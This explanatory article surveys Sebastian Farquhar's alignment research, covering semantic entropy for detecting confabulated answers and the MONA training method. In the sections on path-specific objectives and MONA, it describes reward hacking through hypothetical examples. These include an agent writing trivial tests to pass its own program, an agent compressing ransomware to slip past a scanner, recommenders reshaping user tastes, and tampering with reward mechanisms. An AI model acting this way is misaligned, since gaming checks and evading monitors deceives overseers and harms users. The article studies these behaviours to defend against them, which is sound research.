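# Sebastian Farquhar's alignment research: semantic entropy and MONA

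## Farquhar's research programme and the ideas behind it

Sebastian Farquhar is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. He is best known for two works. The first, published in *Nature* in 2024, uses semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement in meaning, to detect answers that a language model makes up. The second, from 2025, is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method of training AI agents that removes their incentive to game the training signal through multi-step plans.

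According to his profile at OATML, Yarin Gal's machine learning group in Oxford, Sebastian Farquhar was a member from 2017 to 2025, completed his doctorate under Gal, and has worked on DeepMind's safety team since 2022. Christ Church, an Oxford college, elected him to a junior research fellowship in computer science in 2021. He has a master's degree in physics and philosophy, and he worked in technology policy and strategy consulting before machine learning. In a short biography for MATS, a mentoring programme, he says his main professional goal is to reduce the expected harm from catastrophic outcomes of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

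The *Nature* paper is Oxford work by Farquhar, Jannik Kossen, Lorenz Kuhn and Gal. Farquhar had been at DeepMind for two years when it appeared, but Google DeepMind's safety team listed it among its members' collaborations with outsiders in an August 2024 research summary. *MONA* (2025) is a DeepMind team paper that Farquhar led and wrote with Vikrant Varma, David Lindner, David Elson, Caleb Biddulph, Ian Goodfellow and Rohin Shah.

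Semantic entropy draws on the statistics of uncertainty, while MONA draws on the study of the incentives that training gives an agent.

### Sampling, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To produce an answer, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The model therefore gives each question a probability distribution over possible answers, and asking the same question ten times draws ten samples, which may agree or differ.

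Shannon entropy measures the scatter. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and its unit is the bit. Take a question with two possible answers. If the model gives each a probability of one half, the entropy is 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow. At 90 per cent against 10 it falls to about 0.47 bits, and if one answer is certain it is zero.

Entropy measures the amount of uncertainty but not its source. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. So does the first toss of a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, if nobody knows which. One toss of the trick coin reveals every later result, whereas a thousand tosses of the fair coin leave the next one just as uncertain. Statisticians call the trick coin's uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge and more data could reduce it. The fair coin's uncertainty is irreducible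 noise.

Bayesian statistics offers a way to separate them. Each hypothesis is given a probability, here "two heads" and "two tails" for the trick coin. The epistemic part is the entropy of the prediction averaged over the hypotheses, minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. For the trick coin this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, since the toss is certain under each hypothesis, and for the fair coin it is 1 − 1 = 0.

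### Bayesian networks and the choice of data

With two hypotheses this is arithmetic. In a neural network, each hypothesis is a setting of all the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there may be millions of weights or many more. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over all possible settings, called the posterior, and averages its predictions over that distribution. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a large network, so the predictions depend on how it is approximated. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning publications, lists nineteen papers under Farquhar's name. The four from 2020 and 2021 all deal with such approximations or with the choice of data.

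Of the common approximations, the mean-field one takes the least computation. It gives each weight its own bell curve and ignores any dependence between weights. A million weights then need two million numbers, whereas recording how every pair of weights varies together would take about 500 billion. Mean-field networks had a poor reputation, and in the papers he wrote at OATML, Farquhar attributes their problems to a different cause than the usual one.

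*Radial Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), with Michael Osborne and Gal, attributes the unstable training of mean-field networks to the geometry of high-dimensional space. A bell curve in one dimension has most of its probability near the centre, but in a million dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell about a thousand standard deviations out, so every sampled network is far from the average one. The paper's method draws a random direction and, separately, a distance sampled from a one-dimensional bell curve, which brings the samples back towards the centre. The resulting networks were robust to the choice of training settings, unlike mean-field ones, and coped with a large medical application without special tuning.

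Most researchers regarded the independence assumption as severely restrictive. Farquhar, Lewis Smith and Gal argued in *Liberty or Depth* (2020) that it is not severely restrictive in deep networks. Two layers in sequence, with nothing between them, act like one layer whose weights are sums of products. Because those products share factors, the combined weights depend on one another even though the original weights do not. Depth can thus supply the correlations that the approximation leaves out. The paper proves several such results. It tests them in small networks against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that tracks the true posterior closely, and in large networks by comparing approximations with and without correlations. The proofs concern what a deep mean-field network can represent and do not establish that training will find that representation.

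A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty is useful in active learning, where a model chooses which examples a human should label next. This reduces the number of labels needed but makes the sample unrepresentative. If 90 per cent of cases in a pool are easy, with an average error of 0.1, and 10 per cent are hard, with an average error of 1, the true average error is 0.19. A model that requests equal numbers of each will measure 0.55. Weighting each easy case by 1.8 and each hard one by 0.2 restores the correct figure. *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021), by Farquhar, Gal and Tom Rainforth, formalizes this bias and derives weights to remove it.

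Less expectedly, the bias can help when a network has far more weights than data, so removing it can be a mistake. Such a network fits its training examples too closely, so its training error understates the true error. Favouring hard cases has the opposite effect, and the two distortions can offset each other. This may also explain why active learning methods that ignored the bias had worked. Kossen, later a co-author of the *Nature* paper, applied the idea to evaluation with Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth. Their *Active Testing* (2021) chooses which test examples are worth labelling and corrects the estimate afterwards.

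BALD, a standard score for choosing informative examples, measures how much a label would reveal about the network's weights, using the same subtraction as in the coin example. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), whose first author is Freddie Bickford Smith, argues that weights are the wrong target. BALD doesn't account for the inputs the model will face in use, so it tends to favour odd examples that reveal a lot about the weights but do little to improve predictions on those inputs. The paper proposes expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures how much a label would reduce uncertainty about those predictions. EPIG led to better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models, but using it requires being able to specify or sample the inputs the model will face.

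Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar applied a similar idea to language in 2023, when they introduced semantic entropy. It measures uncertainty about the meaning of an answer, so different wordings of the same meaning do not count as disagreement.

### From uncertainty to incentives

Measuring a system's uncertainty accurately does not help if the system has learned to do the wrong thing confidently. The relevant theory for that problem is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. The system, called the agent, observes the state of its environment and acts, then the environment changes and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Ordinary RL credits each action with the rewards that follow it through the rest of the episode, so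 training can favour an action that earns nothing now if it sets up a reward later.

This is how RL produces both planning and reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through behaviour the designer would not want if they understood it. For example, a content recommender that earns a point per click can do well by learning what its users like, but also by making their tastes more predictable.

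Writing a better reward would require somebody to specify which tastes people ought to have, so Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, aim instead for an agent with no reason to influence "delicate" parts of the world. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate influence over it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since there may be no ranking of them that a designer could ethically write down. Asset prices are another, because the law may forbid deliberately moving them. The mechanism that computes the reward is also delicate, because an agent might alter it so that it no longer punishes the alteration.

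Their tool is the causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues had proved that, with a single decision, such a graph allows an incentive to control a variable Z exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the action through Z to the reward. Nobody can delete arrows from the real world, but a designer can delete them from the calculation that scores the agent. Let Z(a) be the course that the delicate state takes after action a, and ā some default action. Ordinary RL looks for the action that maximizes the expected value of

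U(a, Z(a))

where U is the total reward. The path-specific objective is instead

U(a, Z(ā))

in which everything else responds to the agent's action as usual, while the delicate state develops as it would have done under the default. Changing Z now gains the agent nothing.

In a toy example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person aside and earns 10. The path-specific objective holds the person's position fixed in the calculation, so the short way appears blocked whatever the agent does, and the agent takes the long way for 1. A wiser designer might have included a penalty of 11 for pushing the person. If that penalty is then applied to what each agent did, the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific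 agent still scores 1.

The agent still responds to where the person is. Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version that acts at random a tenth of the time and so sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, this agent takes the short way. The approach aims to keep an agent from using a delicate state as a means while still letting it respond to that state, unlike methods that penalize an agent for changing its surroundings for any reason.

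Their larger experiment simulates a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users grow more interested in whatever they see, and those who click become more likely to return. Every ten steps, the best recommenders in a population replace the worst, which favours recommenders whose users have become predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate and changed only the score used for this selection. They tried three approximations of how preferences would change by default: their course under a random recommender, their course under a simple rule for how tastes evolve, and the starting preferences held fixed. Across 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time.

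However, the drift did not stop. In this simulation, showing users a topic raises their interest in it, so even a recommender that picks articles at random causes some drift, and an accurate one shows people the same topics repeatedly. The method removes the agent's incentive to cause an effect but not the effect itself, so it makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. Farquhar and colleagues concede that stability is hard to prove, and note that the content a user finds most interesting may also be the content that radicalizes them. In addition, when effects unfold over more than one step, experiments cannot in general identify the quantity the objective needs, so the designer must have a simulator or make further assumptions.

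These restrictions are serious, and the designer must also specify the delicate part of the world in advance. Still, the paper shows how to fix an incentive without fixing the reward, and its approach includes several earlier proposals against reward tampering as special cases. In its 2024 summary, Google DeepMind credits research on causal incentives with informing later safety methods, including process supervision, which judges an agent's steps as well as its results. In *MONA*, Farquhar and colleagues also leave the agent's environment unchanged and change what training optimizes, combining short-sighted optimization with a far-sighted reward.

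Around 2022, some researchers hoped that a language model contains only a few internal features that behave like truth. If so, one could list them, find the one that encodes the model's own beliefs, and build an honest system on it. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), another DeepMind paper on which Farquhar worked, set out to refute this. Search methods of the time looked for features that give opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, and that give those verdicts confidently. But a feature that tracks what some character in the text believes also has both properties. In 2024, Google DeepMind judged that the paper had only partly succeeded. It found many prominent features that several of the search methods wrongly identified as the model's beliefs, but not the large variety of truth-like features it was looking for, probably because the model was too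 weak to have them. The result shows that the two properties do not single out belief, though it leaves open whether a better test could.

### Mentoring, and the team's direction in 2026

Farquhar also mentors for MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers, but the evidence about this is thin. In August 2024, Google DeepMind named him among seven team members who had mentored MATS scholars, without saying who worked with him or on what. He is not among the 23 mentors in the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*. For summer 2025, MATS (2025) lists no project of his on agency, evaluations, interpretability or oversight, the tracks closest to his own research, though it lists Lindner, his co-author on MONA, as a mentor. MATS's *Google DeepMind*, the page for the programme's joint stream with DeepMind, lists Victoria Krakovna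 as mentor and does not mention Farquhar. None of these pages connects him to a particular fellow or paper, so they provide no results by which to judge his mentoring.

In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their team's shift towards getting safety work into production models. The team used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superhuman AI. It avoided the everyday safety problems of Gemini, Google's family of models, because these problems took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. In a newer line of work, which they call Deep Alignment, the team now works with the Gemini teams on how those models are trained.

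Shah and Farquhar's main reason is that progress on today's models should carry over to the systems that will substantially speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. They add that early choices may shape how later systems turn out, and that if near-future Gemini models end up driving AI research themselves, those are the models that need to be aligned. The argument depends on progress carrying over, which Shah and Farquhar offer as a judgement without citing any test of it. That judgement reverses one the same team had acted on for years.

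The change extends beyond Deep Alignment. The team's interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders after mostly negative results in practical use. These tools split a model's internal activity into readable features. The researchers have since helped to build probes, small classifiers that read the same internal activity, into Gemini's defences against misuse. Other members work on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They argue that when a task is too hard to solve without written reasoning, that reasoning must contain information about what the model is doing, even if it is often unfaithful on easy tasks. MONA appears elsewhere in the summary, under amplified oversight, the study of how weak overseers can give good incentives to strong systems.

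## Semantic entropy: detecting made-up answers by comparing meanings

People use the word "hallucination" for almost any false statement by a language model. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) deals with one kind, called confabulation, in which an answer is wrong and also arbitrary, in that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In the paper's example, a confabulating model is asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. It sometimes gives the right answer, the mutant protein KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D, although the prompt is identical.

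A model can also be wrong in the same way every time, and asking it again won't expose such an error as it would a confabulation. The model may have picked up a common misconception from its training data, it may make systematic reasoning errors, or training may have rewarded it for misleading people. Farquhar and colleagues set these cases aside because they expect them to have different causes and need different remedies.

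### From sampled answers to a score

A program samples several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments, then sorts them into groups that share a meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that neither could be true while the other was false. The test takes the question into account, because "Paris" entails nothing on its own, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris." A second language model, usually GPT-3.5 in these experiments, judges entailment. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

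The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it:

P(c|x) = Σ P(s|x), over all answers s in group c

Here x is the question, and P(s|x) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Semantic entropy is the Shannon entropy of the groups:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c|x) ln P(c|x), over all groups c

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Nobody can list every answer a model might give, so the program uses the groups it has found and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. It also replaces each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Otherwise, a long answer would be less probable than a short one simply because it has more tokens. Farquhar and colleagues concede that this correction has little theoretical justification, though it helped in their preliminary experiments.

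The discrete variant works without token probabilities, which some companies do not reveal. It uses each group's share of the sampled answers as that group's probability.

Suppose that a model answers the sotorasib question five times, in five different wordings. Three answers mean KRAS G12C, one means KRAS G12D and one names another protein altogether. Entropy over wordings treats them as five equally likely outcomes and comes to ln 5 = 1.61 nats. The discrete semantic entropy is

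−0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.2 ln 0.2 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.95 nats

If all five answers had meant KRAS G12C, the entropy over wordings would still be 1.61, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

The score applies to the question, not to any single answer. In the example, three of the five answers are right, but a user who got one of them would still see a warning. To test the score, Farquhar and colleagues therefore generated one more answer at a low temperature, which favours the most probable tokens, and checked whether the score predicted that this answer was wrong.

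To check a longer passage, such as a biography, a language model splits it into factual claims and, for each one, writes six questions that the claim might answer. The method uses questions because a regenerated sentence might be about the person's family where the old one was about their profession. The original model then answers each question three times, with the preceding text in view. The program computes the semantic entropy of those three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. If more than half of the answers to a question are like "unknown" or "not available", the program treats the uncertainty as maximal. Farquhar and colleagues found that badly aimed questions caused most of the procedure's errors.

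### What changed after 2023

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty* at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They tested it mostly on short answers from OPT, an older family of open models. The *Nature* paper tested newer models and whole-sentence answers. According to OATML's blog post of the same title, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the team also fixed bugs in how the earlier code handled tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Those bugs had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

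The estimator changed too. With K groups, the 2023 version was

−(1/K) Σ ln P(Cᵢ|x)

which Kuhn and colleagues described as an unbiased estimate of semantic entropy. The 2024 version weights each logarithm by the group's probability. OATML reports that this works much better in practice, but remarks that the two should have the same expected value.

The old and new formulas generally give different values. Kuhn and colleagues give an example with two groups, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and a semantic entropy of 0.33. If both groups turn up in the sample, the new formula gives 0.33 and the old one gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2 = 1.20. The old formula would also come to 0.33 if it averaged over sampled answers instead of groups, since the common meaning would then appear nine times as often as the other. But the blog post writes both sums over the same index, so the new formula would also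 have to run over answers. It would then count the common meaning's weight twice and tend to 0.13. The two formulas agree when all groups are equally probable, which is the least useful case.

The error matters because it gives a confident model a very high score for a single stray answer. When two meanings have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the semantic entropy falls to 0.06, while the 2023 formula rises to 2.31. The formula probably worked as well as it did because it also rises with the number of distinct meanings, which is informative in itself. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the largest OPT model's ten answers had 3.89 distinct meanings on average when it got the question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also criticizes the 2023 paper for introducing semantic entropy without proper theoretical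 grounding, and derives its own estimators from the standard theory of uncertainty in classification.

### The *Nature* experiments

Farquhar and colleagues used five sets of questions: TriviaQA, SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (school arithmetic problems). They left out the passages that accompany some questions, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. Six open models from 2023 (three sizes of Llama 2, two of Falcon and one of Mistral) answered 400 test questions from each set. GPT-4 marked their answers against the reference answers.

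Semantic entropy was compared with three other methods. Naive entropy measures uncertainty over token sequences and ignores meaning. P(True) shows the model its own sampled answers and some worked examples, then measures the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being true. Embedding regression trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity to predict whether the answer is right, so it needs labelled examples.

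The main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.687 for embedding regression. The discrete variant of semantic entropy did about as well as the full one. Embedding regression got worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggested it might become more competitive on very capable models.

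AURAC, the area under the rejection accuracy curve, measures the accuracy a user would see if the system declined to answer the most uncertain questions. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right. If it declines 20, including 15 it would have got wrong, it gets 55 of the remaining 80 right, or 69 per cent. AURAC averages this accuracy over all possible cut-offs for declining. Semantic entropy also scored highest on this measure.

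For the test on longer text, GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, and the researchers found 45 of them false. Discrete semantic entropy beat both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 directly whether the claim was likely to be true. P(True) was slightly more accurate only after the system had rejected the most doubtful fifth of the claims. A test on 21 biographies from one model shows that the procedure can work, but not how well it would work on other kinds of text.

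### Errors that do not vary

If a model gives the same answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, whether the answer is true or false. Farquhar and colleagues stress this limitation and warn that the method does not guarantee factuality. How much it matters depends on how many of a model's errors are repeated consistently. They infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, because embedding regression did worse than semantic entropy even though it can in principle detect other errors too. This inference is indirect, since a weak classifier could do worse whatever the mix of errors.

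Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, come closer to measuring the mix. They put factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in many wordings, with different instructions and sampling settings. When the instructions called for an answer, 62 per cent of the questions that a model had got wrong were answered correctly under at least one variation, and 36 per cent never were. They use "confabulation" only for the 36 per cent, which is nearly the opposite of the *Nature* paper's usage. But some of these consistently wrong answers may still vary. A model with no information about someone's birth year may give a different wrong year at each attempt, and semantic entropy would catch that. The share it misses is therefore probably smaller than 36 per cent, though Kim and colleagues did not test semantic entropy.

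In the worst case, the score is lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, found that the answers of four small models, of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, varied less in meaning when they were wrong, and attributes this to wrong answers converging on common misconceptions. This is weak evidence about the method in general, because the study used only 50 questions in each of three domains, and one of the three sets consists of questions chosen because people often get them wrong.

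Long answers are harder to check because a model builds on what it has already written. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run of false claims with the later ones. In four Qwen3 models, semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on the later claims, and there were almost four times as many of them. This is probably because the first mistake becomes part of the context, so new samples agree with it. The *Nature* procedure for biographies is vulnerable to the same problem because it also shows the model the preceding text. But Chakrabarti's comparison covers only false claims, so it does not measure how often a detector would mistake the later ones for true.

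### Grouping answers, and judging them

The method also depends on sorting the answers correctly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The program put these in different groups because the full date entails the year but not the reverse, so it wrongly predicted a confabulation. It can also make the opposite mistake. For a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer.

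No fixed rule can remove such mistakes, because different questions need different levels of precision. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues required entailment in only one direction, as long as neither answer contradicted the other. This looser rule would have grouped the two BSkyB answers together, but it is also more likely to merge answers that differ in substance. OATML advises checking real examples from the intended use before relying on the method.

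In a commentary in *Nature*, Karin Verspoor raised a broader worry about using one language model to evaluate another. The main experiments do this twice, with GPT-3.5 grouping the answers and GPT-4 marking them. The worry is less serious for the grouping, because OATML found that checking whether two answers share a meaning is much easier for a model than answering the question. Grouping also doesn't require a general-purpose model. Kuhn and colleagues had earlier used DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained to detect entailment, and its groupings agreed with human labels 92.7 per cent of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5 per cent on CoQA, a set of conversational questions.

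Using GPT-4 to mark the answers is harder to defend, since any bias in its marks would distort the reported scores. Farquhar and colleagues checked its marks against human judgement and found it the best of the automatic markers they tried. The 2023 paper marked answers without a language model, by their word overlap with the reference answer, and semantic entropy also outperformed the other methods there. The marking therefore probably doesn't explain semantic entropy's advantage, although it may affect the exact size of that advantage.

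### Making it cheaper

OATML estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question alone. With five sampled answers, about half of that computation goes to generating the extra answers and most of the rest to comparing them.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid the extra samples. They compute semantic entropy once for a set of training questions, label each score high or low, and train a simple linear classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the model's internal activity. Training requires no human labels. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer, and can even work before the model starts generating it. In one test, they gave Llama 2 7B passages that were normally withheld. Its accuracy rose from 26 to 78 per cent and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe also predicted lower semantic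 entropy, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

These probes beat probes trained directly on correctness by 2 to 11 AUROC points (on a 100-point scale) on kinds of question absent from their training. On familiar kinds, the two performed about equally. Neither matched full semantic entropy. The probes also need access to the model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Because they learn to predict semantic entropy, they can't be expected to catch the consistent errors that it misses.

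Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, still sample answers but need fewer of them. Suppose a model would give a different answer one time in five. Five samples will all agree about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and the discrete estimate is then zero. Ciosek and colleagues start from a probability distribution over how many meanings there may be and how likely each is, and update it with every sample, so meanings not yet sampled still have some probability. They also use the token probabilities to set a minimum for each meaning, which must be at least as probable as the total for the distinct answers already found that express it. The program stops sampling when its estimate is precise enough, so harder questions get more samples. Overall, it needed 59 per cent of the samples to detect errors equally well, a useful saving but much smaller than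 the one from probes.

### Newer models and newer rivals

Ciosek and colleagues' results also show how the original method's lead depends on the model. The table compares the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy with five samples to the better of P(True) and the probability of a single answer.

| Questions | Llama 2 7B (2023): semantic entropy | Llama 2 7B: better rival | Mistral Small 24B (2025): semantic entropy | Mistral Small 24B: better rival |
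|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.730 | 0.583 | 0.762 | 0.731 |
| SVAMP | 0.849 | 0.631 | 0.866 | 0.843 |
| SQuAD | 0.756 | 0.624 | 0.719 | 0.698 |
| TriviaQA | 0.734 | 0.594 | 0.688 | 0.672 |

Semantic entropy's lead over the other methods is between 0.13 and 0.22 on Llama 2, and about 0.02 or 0.03 on the newer and larger Mistral model. The lead is smaller on Mistral because the other methods score higher there, while semantic entropy scores about the same. This fits Farquhar and colleagues' suggestion about P(True), although two models are not enough to establish a trend.

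Semantic entropy did less well in a larger comparison. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, tested 17 methods on ten models and eight datasets. Their own method combines the average and maximum token uncertainty of a single answer. It scored higher than semantic entropy in 72 per cent of head-to-head comparisons and used a fraction of the computation, though the overall difference in scores was not statistically significant. On GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model from 2024, semantic entropy scored only 0.53 to 0.65, depending on the dataset. Length-normalized entropy, which averages token uncertainty over one answer, scored 0.60 to 0.75 and did better on all eight datasets. On Llama 3 8B, it did better on five.

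These figures call for caution because Villani and colleagues calibrated their method on the same answers they tested it on, and used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, to grade those answers. On some datasets only about 20 of 500 answers were wrong, so the scores are imprecise. Even so, a simple average that needs no calibration also beat semantic entropy, whereas a similar measure had scored a tenth of a point below it in the *Nature* experiments. The case for generating ten samples is therefore much weaker than it was in 2024, at least for short factual questions where token probabilities are available. The newest models in any of these tests date from 2025, so the tests don't show how well semantic entropy works on the far stronger models of late 2026.

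## How MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking

The *Nature* paper did not address models that err consistently because training rewarded them for misleading people. MONA targets failures of this kind by changing what training rewards, rather than by detecting them. An agent then gains nothing from one large class of these failures, multi-step reward hacking.

### One step or several

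In a single-step reward hack, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot gets a good rating for flattering a user. Farquhar and colleagues define a multi-step hack as an undesired strategy whose high total reward depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, a coding agent might write tests and then a program that must pass them. A useless program would fail good tests, and trivial tests would earn little reward without a program, but together they can earn full reward. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response that it could react to, so one long reply counts as a single step.

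Multi-step strategies are harder to judge, partly because they are longer. Early actions can also spoil the evidence the overseer will use to judge later ones, and can lead to situations no person has met before. In their forum post on MONA, Farquhar and colleagues add that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. Designers can make steps small enough that each has little impact, whereas rewards over a long horizon encourage an agent to seek resources and other things that help with almost any goal. The case for MONA depends on both claims, which Farquhar and colleagues argue for but do not test.

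Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer encourages that behaviour. Somebody has to recognize the behaviour as bad, find a fix that doesn't break the agent, and replace the running agent before it does serious damage. Recognizing bad behaviour becomes impossible once the agent's strategies go beyond what the overseer understands.

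Patching a reward hack can also make it harder to detect. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is being trained to make money and discovers ransomware, but a scanner catches the malicious code as the agent sends it out. If the developers penalize the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, ordinary RL may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. The alarms would then stop, and the developers would have no sign that the patch had failed. Under MONA, the agent would gain nothing by compressing the code unless the overseer saw some merit in compression. The overseer would not need to have anticipated the trick.

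### The two objectives

Ordinary RL trains the action aᵢ in state sᵢ to maximize the expected value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …

up to the end of the episode. The discount γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA trains the same action to maximize

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. Leaving out the later rewards is the myopic optimization in MONA's name, and has the same effect as setting γ to zero.

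MONA optimizes each action only for its immediate reward, so the agent's foresight has to come from the overseer's approval. An ordinary RL agent acquires foresight by trying strategies and learning which ones earn high reward, including strategies that nobody understands. A MONA agent acquires it from the overseer's opinion of each action. The overseer can take as long as they like to form that opinion, and even commission research, but must not look at what the action led to. Unlike path-specific objectives, MONA does not require specifying in advance which parts of the world are delicate.

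MONA requires only a small change to the training program. The agent works through complete episodes as usual. The program then splits each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward if the reward doesn't already include it, and runs a standard update that makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The second one-step episode starts from the state the first action produced, but its reward never counts towards the first action.

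In an invented example, the coding agent can write either thorough or trivial tests. The overseer scores the tests as soon as they are written, and this score combines the immediate reward and the approval. The later reward depends on how many of those tests the agent's program passes.

| Tests | Score now | Reward later | Total under ordinary RL (γ = 1) | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
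| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Trivial | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

Ordinary RL picks the trivial tests, while MONA picks the thorough ones. Only extreme discounting would fix ordinary RL, since the trivial tests win for any γ above 0.125. A penalty would work only if it lowered the score for trivial tests below 0.50, so the overseer would need some idea of how much the trick will earn later. With MONA, the overseer only has to rank the thorough tests first.

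If the overseer gets that ranking wrong and gives the trivial tests 0.95, an agent trained with MONA picks them too, because 0.95 is higher than 0.90. MONA doesn't prevent the agent from taking a single action that the overseer overrates. It also doesn't discourage the agent from cheating within the second step, for instance by writing a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend combining MONA with amplified oversight, which they also call scalable oversight.

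### What the theorems establish

The main theorem uses the causal influence diagrams from the work on path-specific objectives. Under ordinary RL, an action affects the present state and, through it, later states. Each of these states affects a reward the action is optimized for, so the agent has an incentive to control them all. Under MONA, each action is optimized only for its immediate reward and the approval. The diagram still has arrows from the action to later states, but none from those states to a reward the action is optimized for, so the agent no longer has an incentive to control them.

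The proof is a few lines long and holds only if the diagram is correct. If the overseer waited to see an action's outcome before approving it, the diagram would need an arrow from later states to the approval, and the theorem would no longer apply.

Two more theorems concern how capable a MONA agent can be. If the approval for an action equals the reward that an optimal agent could expect to collect from the next state onwards, then MONA's total for each action is the best total that can follow from it, and always choosing the action with the highest total is optimal. If the approval instead equals what a human expert could expect to collect after taking over at the next state, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every starting point, whereas an agent that copied the expert perfectly would only match the expert. The MONA agent can do better because at every step it makes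 the best choice on the assumption that the expert will take over at the next state.

But both results measure success by the reward, which is what a hack exploits. If the overseer added ideal approval to the scores in the example, the trivial tests would total 1.85 again and MONA would choose them. So the optimality theorem and the safety argument need different kinds of approval. MONA is safer than ordinary RL only where the overseer's approval differs from ideal approval, because the overseer either does not foresee the trick or does not want it.

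The incentive theorem also describes what training encourages, which may differ from what the agent does. Each step toward a disastrous hack might look best to the overseer. An agent might also have acquired its own goals elsewhere in training and use a single action to commit itself to a course that serves them. The essay *Non-myopia stories* describes several ways this could happen, using the example of an AI that is rewarded each day for the stamps it collected that day. If training tends to produce simple goals, the AI may end up wanting stamps in general, not just that day's.

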